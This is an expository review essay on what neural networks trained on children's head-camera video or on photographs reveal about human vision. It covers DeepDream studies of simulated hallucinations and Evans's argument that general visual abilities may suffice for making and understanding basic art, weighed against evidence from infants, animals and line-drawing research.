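Orhan and colleagues used SAYCam, a set of recordings from head cameras that three children wore for one to two hours a week between the ages of about 6 and 32 months. It contains roughly 500 hours of video. They trained a separate MobileNet for each child, without category labels. They cut the video into segments of 288 seconds and trained the network to identify which segment each frame came from. The loss is the usual $-\log P_y$, but the label of a frame recorded $t$ seconds into the video is

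$$y=\lfloor t/288\rfloor .$$

The 221 hours from the child known as S therefore give about 2,760 categories. To do well, a network has to ignore fast changes, such as a turn of the head, and respond to things that last for minutes, such as the room or a toy.

To test the features, the researchers kept them fixed and trained a linear classifier on labelled ImageNet photographs. It was right 20.9% of the time with features from child S, 18.1% with those from child A and 17.6% with those from child Y, compared with 1.2% for an untrained network. These scores measure how much information the features contain about ImageNet's categories, although the networks couldn't have named anything from the video alone.

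Orhan and Lake (2023), in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, got better results with vision transformers and a newer training method, which gives altered copies of the same image similar representations. They tested the networks on nine tasks, such as labelling objects and scenes or marking where an object is. The table gives each network's average score as a percentage of the same design's score after training on all of ImageNet.

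| Training images | Relative score |
|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 100% |
| Short YouTube clips, 200 hours | 74.5% |
| Head cameras of all three children, 472 hours | 70.2% |
| Head camera of child S, 194 hours | 69.7% |
| One tenth of ImageNet | 69.7% |
| Head camera of child A, 141 hours | 66.5% |
| Head cameras of adults, 200 hours | 65.6% |
| Head camera of child Y, 137 hours | 64.5% |
| None (random weights) | 18.6% |

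Training on video from one child was about as useful as training on 128,000 ImageNet photographs. This is a strong result, because even the children's combined video amounts to only about 40 days of waking life. The gap between the video-trained networks and the one trained on all of ImageNet may exaggerate the disadvantage of training without photographs, because six of the nine tasks used photographs.

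The head-camera networks responded more to backgrounds and contours, and less to the main object, than the network trained on all of ImageNet. But networks trained on small parts of ImageNet had the same weakness, so it may come from seeing too few objects against too few backgrounds rather than from anything peculiar to a child's view.

Orhan and Lake also trained networks to complete a picture from its top half. The network trained on child S's video could continue an object's colour, texture and rough outline, but it couldn't produce plausible legs for a dog. For pictures of isolated objects, the networks trained on video from children A and Y had Fréchet Inception Distances of about 63, against 24 for the ImageNet network (lower is better). For frames from child S's video, all three scored between 60 and 63. So the ImageNet network completed a child's view about as well as the networks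 trained on other children's video, and it completed pictures of objects much better. The comparison isn't exact, because the ImageNet network encoded images more coarsely.

Later work has used the same recordings in other ways or collected more. *Self-supervised learning of video representations from a child's perspective* (2024) trains on clips from SAYCam, which keep the motion that separate frames lose. *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* (2025) uses child S's video to study how a network matches words to objects. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026) uses BabyView, a newer collection of 868 hours of video, mostly from 34 young children. It also trains a version on 132 hours from one child. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) trains models that combine images and language on BabyView. It cautions that questions remain about an earlier result in which a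 network learned to link words to objects from 61 hours of one child's recordings.

Head-camera video is still a poor copy of what a child sees. SAYCam's video comes from a single camera rather than two eyes, and its frames are often blurred. A child also chooses what to pick up and look at, while the network receives whatever the camera recorded. Orhan and Lake note that these differences could make their results underestimate what a child can learn from seeing. But their training algorithm is biologically implausible, which could make the results an overestimate.

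### What their images could show

Orhan and Lake's group did not apply feature visualisation or style transfer to the networks in either study. The 2020 study shows real frames that strongly activated particular units, including some that responded to car seats, computers and floors. The later study included stylised images in a robustness test, but averaged the results with those for 16 other kinds of altered image. The studies therefore do not show whether a network trained on a child's view would produce art-like pictures.

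Style transfer would be a poor test of whether a network trained on photographs learns different representations from one trained on video frames, since it works even when VGG's weights are random. DeepDream would be more informative because what appears in its images depends on training. A fair comparison would train two networks with the same architecture, one on photographs and the other on an equal number of video frames.

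Training data filmed from a child's point of view would still contain pictures. "Book" was one of the two most common labels in child S's annotated video, and books for toddlers are usually full of drawings. Toy animals are stylised too. Only about 1% of ImageNet is art, so a toddler's video may well contain a higher proportion of it.

### DeepDream in virtual reality

DeepDream pictures look rather like descriptions of psychedelic hallucinations. One could claim that the pictures resemble an experience people report, that the network produces them by the same mechanism that produces hallucinations in the brain, or that the network itself has an experience. Experiments in which people look at the pictures mainly test the first of these claims.

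In *A Deep-Dream Virtual Reality Platform for Studying Altered Perceptual Phenomenology* (2017), Suzuki, Roseboom and colleagues studied altered visual experience with a system they called the Hallucination Machine. They filmed a panoramic video on a university campus, applied DeepDream to every frame using a fairly deep layer of GoogLeNet, and showed the result in a virtual reality headset. To keep the patterns stable, they blended part of each altered frame into the next, so some of the dreamlike flow may come from the blending rather than the network.

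Twelve people watched the altered video and the original, and rated each on 17 aspects of experience. After correction for multiple tests, the altered video scored significantly higher on seven, including intensity, patterns, strangeness and vividness.

The comparison with psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms, was much weaker. None of the 12 people took it. The researchers used ratings from an earlier study of 15 people and calculated a Bayes factor for each question:

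$$BF=\frac{P(\text{data}\mid\text{the ratings differ})}{P(\text{data}\mid\text{the ratings do not differ})}.$$

Suzuki and colleagues counted values above 3 as evidence of a difference and values below 1/3 as evidence of no difference. Of the 14 questions they could compare, only the one about intensity had a value above 3, with the video rated less intense than the drug. The lowest value was 0.36, so no question provided evidence of no difference. They describe the two experiences as broadly similar, but on most questions the data were too weak to settle whether the experiences differed.

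A second experiment tested whether the video would distort people's sense of time, as psychedelics reportedly do. Twenty-two new participants tried to hold down a mouse button for one, two or four seconds while watching either video. With one person excluded, the Bayes factor for an effect of the video was 0.19, which is evidence that it had none. Participants' judgements of how long the videos lasted and how fast time passed didn't differ either, though they felt less "really there" in the altered video. Suzuki and colleagues suggest that a distorted sense of time may depend on a drug's wider effects. The method is well suited to this question because it changes what people see without a drug's other effects.

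### Brain recordings and cognitive tests

Greco, Gallitto and colleagues (2021), in *Increased Entropic Brain Dynamics during DeepDream-Induced Altered Perceptual Phenomenology*, looked for a resemblance in brain activity. Twenty people watched a two-minute film clip and then its DeepDream version while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity (EEG). The main measure was based on permutation entropy, which describes how unpredictable a signal is. A program takes five successive values and notes their order from smallest to largest. There are 120 possible orders, and if order $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of the total, the entropy is

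$$H=-\frac{1}{\log 120}\sum_{i=1}^{120}p_i\log p_i .$$

A steadily rising signal always gives the same order, so $H=0$. Pure noise gives every order equally often, so $H=1$. The researchers used a version that gives larger fluctuations more weight.

Entropy at the front of the head was higher during the DeepDream clip, and fast activity at different electrodes was more closely linked. Greco and colleagues conclude that DeepDream and psychedelic drugs induce similar brain patterns. But nobody in the study took a drug, and Lempel–Ziv complexity, another measure of unpredictability, showed no significant difference, even though *The entropic brain today* lists it among the measures that psychedelics most reliably affect. The DeepDream clip also always came second, and the study included no other strange video for comparison, so the results could reflect tiredness or a reaction to any bizarre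 clip.

In *Simulated visual hallucinations in virtual reality enhance cognitive flexibility*, Rastelli, Greco and colleagues (2022) tested 52 people and varied the order of the videos. Participants again rated DeepDream video higher than ordinary video for intensity, patterns, strangeness and vividness, so the difference seems reliable.

The evidence for the flexibility claimed in the title is less convincing. When asked for unusual uses of objects such as a newspaper, participants gave 371 different answers after DeepDream and 339 after ordinary video, but the difference was not significant. They were also no faster or more accurate after DeepDream on the Stroop task, which involves identifying the colour of a word while ignoring its meaning.

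The positive results come from further analysis. In a model fitted to the Stroop responses, automatic reactions played a smaller role after DeepDream. A network linking answers that tended to come from the same people had shorter paths, averaging 3.4 steps against 4.1. Rastelli and colleagues tested the path lengths by leaving out one answer or participant at a time and comparing the resulting networks. These networks share nearly all their data, so the very low p-values probably make the result look more certain than it is.

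### From resemblance to mechanism

Among later articles, *Virtual reality and psychedelics* proposes DeepDream for treating alcohol use disorder and calls it a "biologically plausible" simulation. *A predictive coding approach to psychedelic virtual-induced hallucinations and creative cognition* describes DeepDream's images much as it describes perception, as the result of interpreting and predicting the world.

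The underlying theory is that the brain combines signals from the eyes with its own expectations, and that hallucinations occur when the expectations have too much weight. DeepDream looks similar because it imposes learned features on a scene. Suzuki and colleagues call this parallel "functional (though not computational)", a qualification that matters because DeepDream changes the picture, whereas a drug changes the brain. Participants in these experiments watched a strange video with normally working visual systems, so their ratings can't show how a brain would produce such images by itself. Similarly, blurring a photograph can show how a short-sighted person sees, but not what is wrong with the eye.

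The resemblance is also partly deliberate. Suzuki and colleagues chose a deep layer and adjusted the blending to make the hallucinations dramatic and vivid. What the hallucinations depict comes from ImageNet, so it isn't a prediction of what someone on psilocybin would see.

*Beyond the reducing valve* (Suzuki, 2026) develops the analogy into a theory. It proposes that psychedelic patterns appear when weakened expectations about natural scenes expose the features the brain uses for classification. Under this theory, hallucinations in Parkinson's disease, which can look like real people or animals, involve strong but incorrect expectations. Suzuki reports that adding an image generator to the optimisation makes the pictures more realistic, and that pictures made with different settings match the ratings of different patient groups well.

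Optimisation without constraints produces noise, so weakening the constraints does not by itself make a picture look psychedelic. As Suzuki notes, researchers have derived the basic geometric forms of psychedelic hallucinations from the structure of V1 without using a classifier, which offers a rival explanation. The unrecognisable metamers of standard networks also give reason to doubt that a classifier's features closely match the brain's.

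Suzuki separates structural analogies and useful metaphors from testable hypotheses, and proposes an experiment in which people judge whether generated images are real. One prediction is that people will judge images to be real after fewer optimisation steps when a generator is used. This would probably happen whatever causes hallucinations, because the generator was trained to imitate natural images. Greco and colleagues suggest comparing DeepDream directly with a drug, which would test the resemblance better but would not identify the mechanism.

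Suzuki's 2026 paper treats networks as devices for generating stimuli. All the reports of experience in these studies came from people, and neither of Suzuki's papers claims that the network has experiences.

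## The argument from networks to human art

Evans introduced sensory optimisation in an article that is mainly about people. It opens with stylised pictures from several cultures, including bulls on a Sumerian lyre, a carved Nigerian door and a Picasso portrait. Viewers can usually tell what such pictures show even if they know little about the culture they come from. Evans uses networks trained on photographs to argue that recognising these pictures may not require abilities specific to art.

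### Art-specific and generalist positions

On the art-specific position, understanding stylised pictures requires skills specific to art. People might inherit these skills as an "art instinct", or learn them by growing up among pictures whose symbols are largely arbitrary, like words. On the generalist position, the abilities people use to recognise ordinary animals and objects are enough.

The inherited and learned versions of the art-specific position need different tests, because a child who has never seen a picture could still have an art instinct.

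| Who recognises the picture | Could they have learned a pictorial code? | Could they have an art instinct? |
|---|---|---|
| An adult who grew up with pictures | Yes | Yes |
| A child kept from pictures | Unlikely | Yes |
| An animal with no training on pictures | Unlikely | Very unlikely |
| A network trained on photographs | Only from stray artwork | No |

Evans's argument has four steps:

1. A network trained on photographs has learned almost nothing about art, so it resembles a child deprived of art.
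2. Feature visualisation and style transfer can use this network to make stylised images.
3. If the network can make such images, it must also comprehend them.
4. People have general vision too, and can make images by a similar process, so general abilities could be enough for human art.

The first step is roughly true for ImageNet, and the second is true if "make" includes the work of the optimisation program. The third and fourth steps are much less certain.

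### The Sensory Optimization Hypothesis

Evans turns the fourth step into a hypothesis with two premises:

- (a) Any system that recognises things as well as people do, and can perform sensory optimisation, can understand and make basic visual art.
- (b) People can perform sensory optimisation.

Sensory optimisation here means shaping a physical object for its effects on one's own vision. "Basic visual art" covers coherent and expressive pictures, including ones in new styles, but not everything art can communicate.

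The hypothesis predicts that art appeared once people had enough general intelligence to make it, without a special adaptation or visual language. Artists should be able to borrow a style without art-specific abilities. Children should understand pictures early, and adults from cultures without pictures should need little instruction to understand them. Evans makes no firm prediction about other primates.

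Premise (b) needs to specify that people can do this using only general abilities. If sensory optimisation itself depended on an art instinct, both premises could be true and the generalist position false. The evidence for premise (a) is also incomplete. ImageNet classifiers don't have human-level recognition, so one has to assume that a better recogniser would be better at making art. That assumption is plausible, although VGG is better at style transfer than the more accurate ResNet.

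Even a sound argument would show only that general abilities could be enough for making art. People might still have an art instinct that makes it easier.

### From making an image to understanding it

Style transfer can give a photograph of a dog the texture of a crayon drawing. Evans reasons that the network must recognise the dog in the result, even though it was never trained on a dog with that texture. One objection is that the program optimised the image to produce this response. Evans replies that people recognise the dog too.

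This suggests that the image isn't an adversarial trick, but it doesn't show that the network understands it. An untrained VGG can't recognise a dog, yet He and colleagues used one to make style transfer images comparable to those made with a trained one. The content loss keeps edges and shapes roughly in place, and people looking at the image recognise the dog. In Evans's examples, the program also started from the content photograph, which already contained the dog.

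How much the images tell us about understanding depends on the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{people recognise the image}\mid\text{the network understands it})}{P(\text{people recognise the image}\mid\text{the network does not})}.$$

If people recognised 95% of images made with a trained network and 90% of those made with an untrained one, the ratio would be about 1.06, which is hardly any evidence.

The dogs in DeepDream images are better evidence of learning, but they don't test whether the network can recognise what a woodcut or sketch depicts. Photo-trained networks can only partly recognise the subjects of artworks that nobody optimised for them, doing far better than chance but far worse than people.

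Charlie Steiner raised a related objection in a comment on *Neural nets as a model for how humans make and understand visual art* (Owain_Evans, 2019), Evans's post announcing the article on the forum LessWrong. Steiner suggested that people had in effect trained DeepDream to make art by adjusting its settings until the results looked good. Evans replied that DeepDream's regulariser is very simple and quite different from training on art.

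Evans is right that the dogs couldn't have come from the tuning. Picking the best of 1,000 settings conveys at most $\log_2 1000 \approx 10$ bits of information about what people like. But this limit applies only to the choice between settings. The regulariser itself can contain much more information, especially if it includes an image generator.

Steiner's point weakens the earlier reply about human recognition. If researchers keep the settings that give recognisable images, people's ability to recognise those images is partly a result of the selection. Fixing the settings before anyone saw the pictures would be a better check.

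### Medium transfer

Style transfer imitates the look of charcoal or oil paint, but artists have to work within the limits of real materials. Evans proposes an extension called medium transfer, which keeps the content loss and replaces the style loss with those limits. For a woodcut, the program would search over possible cuts $c$:

$$c^*=\arg\min_c\ \lVert\Phi(M(c))-\Phi(x_0)\rVert^2,$$

where $M(c)$ is the print that the cuts produce, $x_0$ is the photograph and $\Phi$ gives the activations at a deep layer.

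Because the program matches activations instead of pixels, it can keep a boundary that matching pixels would lose. Suppose two neighbouring areas of a photograph have brightness 0.9 and 0.6, and the print allows only black (0) or white (1). Matching the brightness of each area makes both white, so the boundary disappears. Suppose the layer also has an edge unit with activation $\min(1,\,3|x_1-x_2|)$. Its activation is 0.9 for the photograph, 0 for the all-white print, and 1 for a print with one white and one black area. Matching the edge unit therefore keeps the boundary but makes the brightness less accurate, much as a line drawing does.

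White's prints are a partial version of this idea, though they depict a category rather than a particular photograph. Abrahamsen and Yao (2023), in *Inventing art styles with no artistic training data*, built a closer relative using a simulated paintbrush. One network $A$ looks at a photograph $s$ and chooses brush strokes, a fixed program $M$ paints them, and a second network $D$ tries to reconstruct the photograph from the painting. Training reduces

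$$d_{\text{rec}}\big(D(M(A(s))),\,s\big)+\beta\,d_{\text{realism}}\big(M(A(s)),\,s\big).$$

The first term rewards paintings from which $D$ can recover the photograph, and the second rewards direct resemblance to it.

Without the resemblance term, the system swapped light and dark about half the time. A negative preserves the same information, and the two networks can learn to use either version. A picture can therefore inform a trained reader without looking right to anyone else, as in an arbitrary visual language. The resemblance term favours pictures that a viewer without this training could also use.

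In the LessWrong discussion, the commenter Vaniver argued that the medium limits the comparison between networks and people. People probably made cave paintings to be seen by moving firelight, and an artist has to produce perspective by hand. Evans agreed that the medium is important and added that networks trained on photographs have an advantage with perspective, because every photograph projects a three-dimensional scene onto a flat surface. People worked out perspective before photography, although they had mirrors and simple projection techniques.

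### Human search without gradients

People can't compute gradients or change every part of a picture at once. Suppose someone estimated the gradient for a VGG-sized image by changing each of its 150,528 numbers separately and looking at the result. At one look per second, a single step would take about 42 hours. A drawing made of 20 strokes, each described by five numbers, would need only 100 looks, so the limits of a medium make the search much easier.

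Evans proposes that artists speed up the search further by planning, developing intuitions about which strokes will work, and learning from others. Painters in a tradition can also share the search. A medieval painter might change earlier Madonnas only slightly, and later painters could build on the changes that worked. White's random search and the neuron-guided experiments of Ponce and colleagues show that a search can find effective images without gradients, though in both cases a computer supplied the candidates.

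Artists also need something to optimise. Evans says it is unclear whether people are aware of how strongly features in their brains respond, but they can judge how typical a boxer looks, or which features distinguish a tiger. These judgements can conflict, because a caricature that exaggerates what distinguishes a face also makes it less typical. So it isn't obvious what an artist would be maximising.

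Premise (b) is still the better supported of the two, at least in a modest form. People can alter a picture, look at it and keep the changes that make it look more like its subject. The full definition of sensory optimisation also requires the results to be superstimuli for human vision, and there is much less evidence for that.

The art historian E. H. Gombrich saw artists similarly in *Art and Illusion*. Evans quotes his comparison of the artist to a burglar who can't see inside the lock and feels for the right movement. Hertzmann's *Understanding Visual Art as Computation* credits Gombrich with the point that a picture is constructed through the artist's choices and is not a record of what the artist saw. This fits Evans's account of making art. But if artists needed centuries to develop their techniques, then skilled picture-making depends heavily on knowledge about art, as Evans accepts.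 General abilities may be enough to start the process but not to paint like Vermeer.

### Coherence, emotion and stories

Feature visualisations often contain asymmetrical faces and randomly arranged objects. Evans suggests that convolutional networks rely too much on small regions, and that training on ImageNet doesn't reward them for detecting whether a scene makes sense. Evans expected progress in object recognition to make the images more coherent. Visualisations from CLIP have since shown coherent scenes, but only with a multi-resolution constraint, and CLIP's training data included plenty of art.

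ImageNet's labels leave out emotions and aesthetic qualities, so a classifier trained on them can't be used directly to generate a sad or elegant picture. Evans proposes training on photographs annotated with people's emotional and aesthetic responses. This would be compatible with the generalist position, because people feel fear and notice beauty outside art. It is an open question whether responses to photographs would predict responses to abstract paintings.

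Evans concedes more about ideas and stories. Feature visualisation can't depict the events of a particular war if the network has no information about that war. Style transfer could depict them from a suitable photograph, but whoever chose the photograph would then have supplied most of the story.

Steiner made a similar point about patriotic paintings. A network might imitate them, but Steiner thought that inventing the idea of a patriotic painting requires theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people think and feel. Evans answered that a network trained on photographs with emotional labels could optimise for patriotism and might depict a parade or a national monument. The result could well be patriotic, but a person would still have chosen patriotism as the target. Evans's reply works better for visual illusions, such as a few blobs of paint that look like a crowd from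 a distance, because artists can test these on their own eyes without a theory about the viewer.

### Abstract art and new styles

Steiner also doubted that the model could account for non-representational art such as Kandinsky's, which contains shapes that could be objects but aren't. Evans suggested several objectives that might help, including exciting random features in early layers and combining abstract textures with labels such as "river" or "stairs". Steiner had anticipated this kind of answer and complained that each new artist would need another scheme.

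This is a serious problem, because any picture $x'$ is the optimum of some objective, for example

$$s(x)=-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2.$$

Saying that Kandinsky optimised something explains his paintings only if we can specify the objective without looking at them first. Evans claims only that the model captures some properties of art, which is easier to defend.

Hertzmann argues instead that such images hold our attention because they combine realistic visual cues in unusual ways. A blue apple is a simple case, since its shape and texture fit an apple but its colour doesn't. DeepDream preserves a scene but fills it with the wrong details. Jackson Pollock's drip paintings share some overall statistics with natural scenes, but their details look nothing like nature.

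The two explanations differ somewhat in how quickly they predict an image's appeal will fade. Appeal that comes from surprising combinations should fade as they become familiar, but there is no obvious reason for appeal that comes from intense activation to fade quickly. Hertzmann observes that DeepDream lost its appeal within a year or two, as the same dogs and eyeballs kept appearing. This favours the surprise explanation, but only slightly, because people can also tire of intense stimuli. Hertzmann also separates interest from beauty, so the theory isn't a complete account of art.

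Evans thinks sensory optimisation could invent styles by adjusting the palette, brush size and thickness of paint to suit a subject. For outdoor scenes with positive emotions, Evans expects the style would be closer to Monet's or Turner's than to Egon Schiele's. But images can look like art without this process. *Aesthetics and neural network image representations* (2021) describes random changes to the weights of an image generator trained without human-made art. Many of the resulting images were hard to tell from paintings or sketches at first glance. An image's resemblance to art is therefore weak evidence that it was optimised for a viewer.

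### Children and adults with little experience of pictures

The human study closest to a deprivation experiment is *Pictorial Recognition as an Unlearned Ability* (Hochberg and Brooks, 1962), which tested a 19-month-old boy whose parents had kept pictures away from him as far as they could. He had learned words from toys and other solid objects, and nobody had named a picture in his hearing. The first stage of the study ended after he glimpsed a horse on television and shouted "dog", then pointed to a picture on his high chair and said "baby".

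The researchers showed him 21 drawings and photographs and recorded what he said. With one exception, he saw the outline drawing of an object before any photograph of it. Two judges who hadn't seen the sessions listened to the recordings and tried to pick the object he was looking at each time from a list of eight names. They identified the objects in the line drawings much more often than expected by chance ($p<0.01$).

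The boy had seen billboards, a Japanese print and a few other pictures, so he wasn't completely deprived of them. But nobody had told him what pictures meant, so he could hardly have learned an arbitrary code. The study is good evidence that one child could recognise simple drawings of familiar things without instruction. It can't rule out an art instinct, and it didn't include highly stylised art.

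Experiments with infants provide broader evidence. *Picture recognition in animals and humans* (Bovet and Vauclair, 2000) describes one in which three-month-olds who had never seen photographs looked longer at a photograph of their mother than at one of a stranger. In another, 12-month-olds could match an object to an outline drawing or coloured silhouette after looking at the object for 30 seconds, but not after 15.

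Adults who have never seen pictures sometimes struggle more to recognise what they show, which is hard to explain on the generalist position. Bovet and Vauclair mention a woman who couldn't at first recognise her son in a photograph, and a remote Ethiopian population who recognised drawings gradually and found the task stressful. Deregowski (1972), in *Cultural differences in pictorial perception*, judged such early reports ambiguous, because piecing a picture together slowly suggests learning, but people might still recognise familiar objects without having learned to.

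In some of the reports, people saw the picture almost immediately after someone pointed out a few details. Nobody could learn to read an unfamiliar script from so little instruction, so seeing the picture probably didn't require learning an arbitrary code. These people may simply not have expected a flat sheet of paper to show anything.

Sequences of pictures are different, because people with little exposure to comics or picture books often treat each image as a separate scene, according to *Visual narrative comprehension* (Cohn, 2019). When researchers in Papua New Guinea showed people a series of pictures of one man whose beard grew longer, the viewers thought he was four brothers. They recognised a bearded man in each picture but didn't know he was the same person over time.

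In a Nepalese study that Cohn reviews, only 3% of respondents understood two images as a comparison of events. In a rural Egyptian village, 4–8% of nine-year-olds could draw a coherent picture story, compared with about half of 12-year-olds. Exposure to comics varies with literacy and schooling, so the studies don't isolate the effect of comics. They are still the strongest evidence for art-specific learning, and they concern storytelling, the aspect of art that Evans thought sensory optimisation would handle worst.

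### Recognition and confusion in animals

Animals are useful because they are unlikely to have an adaptation for art. Bovet and Vauclair report that a tame marmoset grabbed at photographs of insects and showed fear at a picture of a cobra. But the marmoset may have mistaken the pictures for real animals. Nine-month-old infants also sometimes try to pick up objects in photographs.

By 18 to 24 months, children clearly do more than this. *Dialogic Book-Sharing as a Privileged Intersubjective Space* describes children who learned a name for a line drawing of an unfamiliar object and, when asked for the thing with that name, chose the real object over the drawing. By age three, children can accept a drawing as showing what its maker intended even when it looks little like the object. A classifier that labels a sketch correctly demonstrates neither ability, and these findings fit Steiner's view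 that some art depends on understanding other people.

Animals often find line drawings harder to recognise than photographs. In one experiment, learning about real objects affected pigeons' responses to photographs in three of four birds and to silhouettes in all four birds tested, but to line drawings in none of the four. Other pigeons have done better with drawings, and chimpanzees have matched line drawings to objects they had touched but not seen. General vision therefore seems to be enough to recognise some drawings, but not reliably across species and tasks.

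Wood and Wood (2024), in *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features of Objects*, reversed the usual deprivation experiment by raising newly hatched chicks with only line drawings to look at. In their first experiment, 11 chicks spent a week with a realistic virtual object and 12 with a moving line drawing. All 11 chicks raised with the realistic object could then recognise it from different viewpoints, while the line-drawing group as a whole performed at chance.

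If people learn to see from real surfaces and then apply this ability to drawings, it makes sense that drawings alone would be poor training for vision. However, each group of chicks was tested with the kind of image it had grown up with, so the experiment doesn't show whether chicks raised with realistic objects would recognise drawings of them.

Semantic dementia, a brain disease that erodes people's knowledge of what things are, gives another hint that drawing relies on general knowledge. *SEVA* (2023), a benchmark for comparing how people and machines understand sketches, notes that the disease is associated with failures to recognise and produce drawings.

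### Why line drawings work

Defenders of the generalist position must explain how vision that developed for real scenes can make sense of black lines on white paper. In *Why Do Line Drawings Work?*, Hertzmann (2020) proposes that we see a basic line drawing as an approximately realistic image of a scene under unusual lighting.

Imagine a matte white object lit only by a lamp at the viewer's position. A point on its surface has brightness

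$$I=\mathbf n\cdot\frac{\mathbf c-\mathbf p}{\lVert\mathbf c-\mathbf p\rVert},$$

where $\mathbf p$ is the point, $\mathbf c$ is the viewer's position and $\mathbf n$ is the direction in which the surface faces. Surfaces facing the viewer are bright, and surfaces seen edge-on are black.

For a distant white ball, the brightness at a fraction $r$ of the way from the centre of its outline to the edge is $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. This is 0.87 halfway out, 0.44 at 90% and 0 at the edge. The picture is mostly pale with a thin dark rim, so a black circle on white paper approximates it reasonably well. Tracing the dark valleys inside more complicated objects adds lines for folds and creases. Algorithms of this kind predict most of the lines that artists draw when asked to copy a three-dimensional model faithfully.

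Hertzmann rejects the philosopher Nelson Goodman's competing view that pictures are a symbolic system like written language, citing the evidence from infants, chimpanzees and people in tribal societies. But his own account leaves room for learning. The lines along the inner edges of a cube don't correspond to dark valleys, and people may have to learn to read them. The same could be true of highly abstract drawings. Vaniver made a similar point about stick figures, which people have long used to communicate. Evans agreed that this history probably helps, but noted that people can pick up new abstract styles quickly.

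In Hertzmann's account, a drawing only has to resemble a possible scene closely enough, whereas in Evans's it has to excite vision more than a real scene does. Hertzmann's account also explains why some drawings are easier to understand than others, which the idea of a superstimulus doesn't do by itself.

*The Role of Edges in Line Drawing Perception* (2021) concludes that any system, biological or engineered, that can understand real images should also understand line drawings. Hertzmann tested this informally with a network trained to estimate depth from photographs and live-action video. The network gave plausible results for some drawings, especially street scenes, but often did badly.

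ImageNet classifiers perform poorly on sketches, which is a problem for this prediction. One can reply that the classifiers don't really understand photographs. This reply would be circular if their failure on drawings were the only evidence for it, but their unrecognisable metamers also give it some support.

### The deprivation experiment that is still missing

Evans wrote in 2019 that nobody had systematically trained a network without art and then tested whether it could understand and create artistic images. Researchers have since done parts of this. Some have trained networks on a child's head-camera video, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained CLIP on web images after removing most of the art.

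Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024), in *Opt-In Art*, came closest on the creative side. They trained an image generator on 9.11 million captioned photographs after filtering out art, then adapted it to each of 17 artists using 9 to 50 paintings. Participants judged how well its images matched an artist's style compared with those of Stable Diffusion, which was trained on a great deal of art. When Stable Diffusion received only the artist's name, 76.2% of participants preferred the images from their generator. When Stable Diffusion used a method that copies style from a reference image, participants chose their generator only 31.5% of the time.

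This supports Evans's prediction that borrowing a style doesn't require long experience of art. Prior exposure to art helped with some methods, though. The reference-image method scored 0.47 on an automatic measure of style with Stable Diffusion and 0.22 with the photo-trained generator. About 0.7% of the filtered images still contained art, mostly sculptures, logos and installations. The model was also trained to make images and then trained on real paintings, so the result doesn't show that recognition alone is enough to produce art.

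A fuller experiment would train one network on first-person video with any pictures in the scenes removed, and a second on the same video with them left in. Both networks would have to recognise drawings and paintings from many cultures that nobody had optimised for the networks. Researchers would then use each network, and an untrained one, to design woodcuts with settings fixed in advance. They would ask people to name what each woodcut shows, without giving them a list of options.

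If the network trained without pictures did about as well as the one trained with them, and much better than the untrained one, that would be strong evidence that general vision can be enough for basic art. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the network might lack general abilities that people have.
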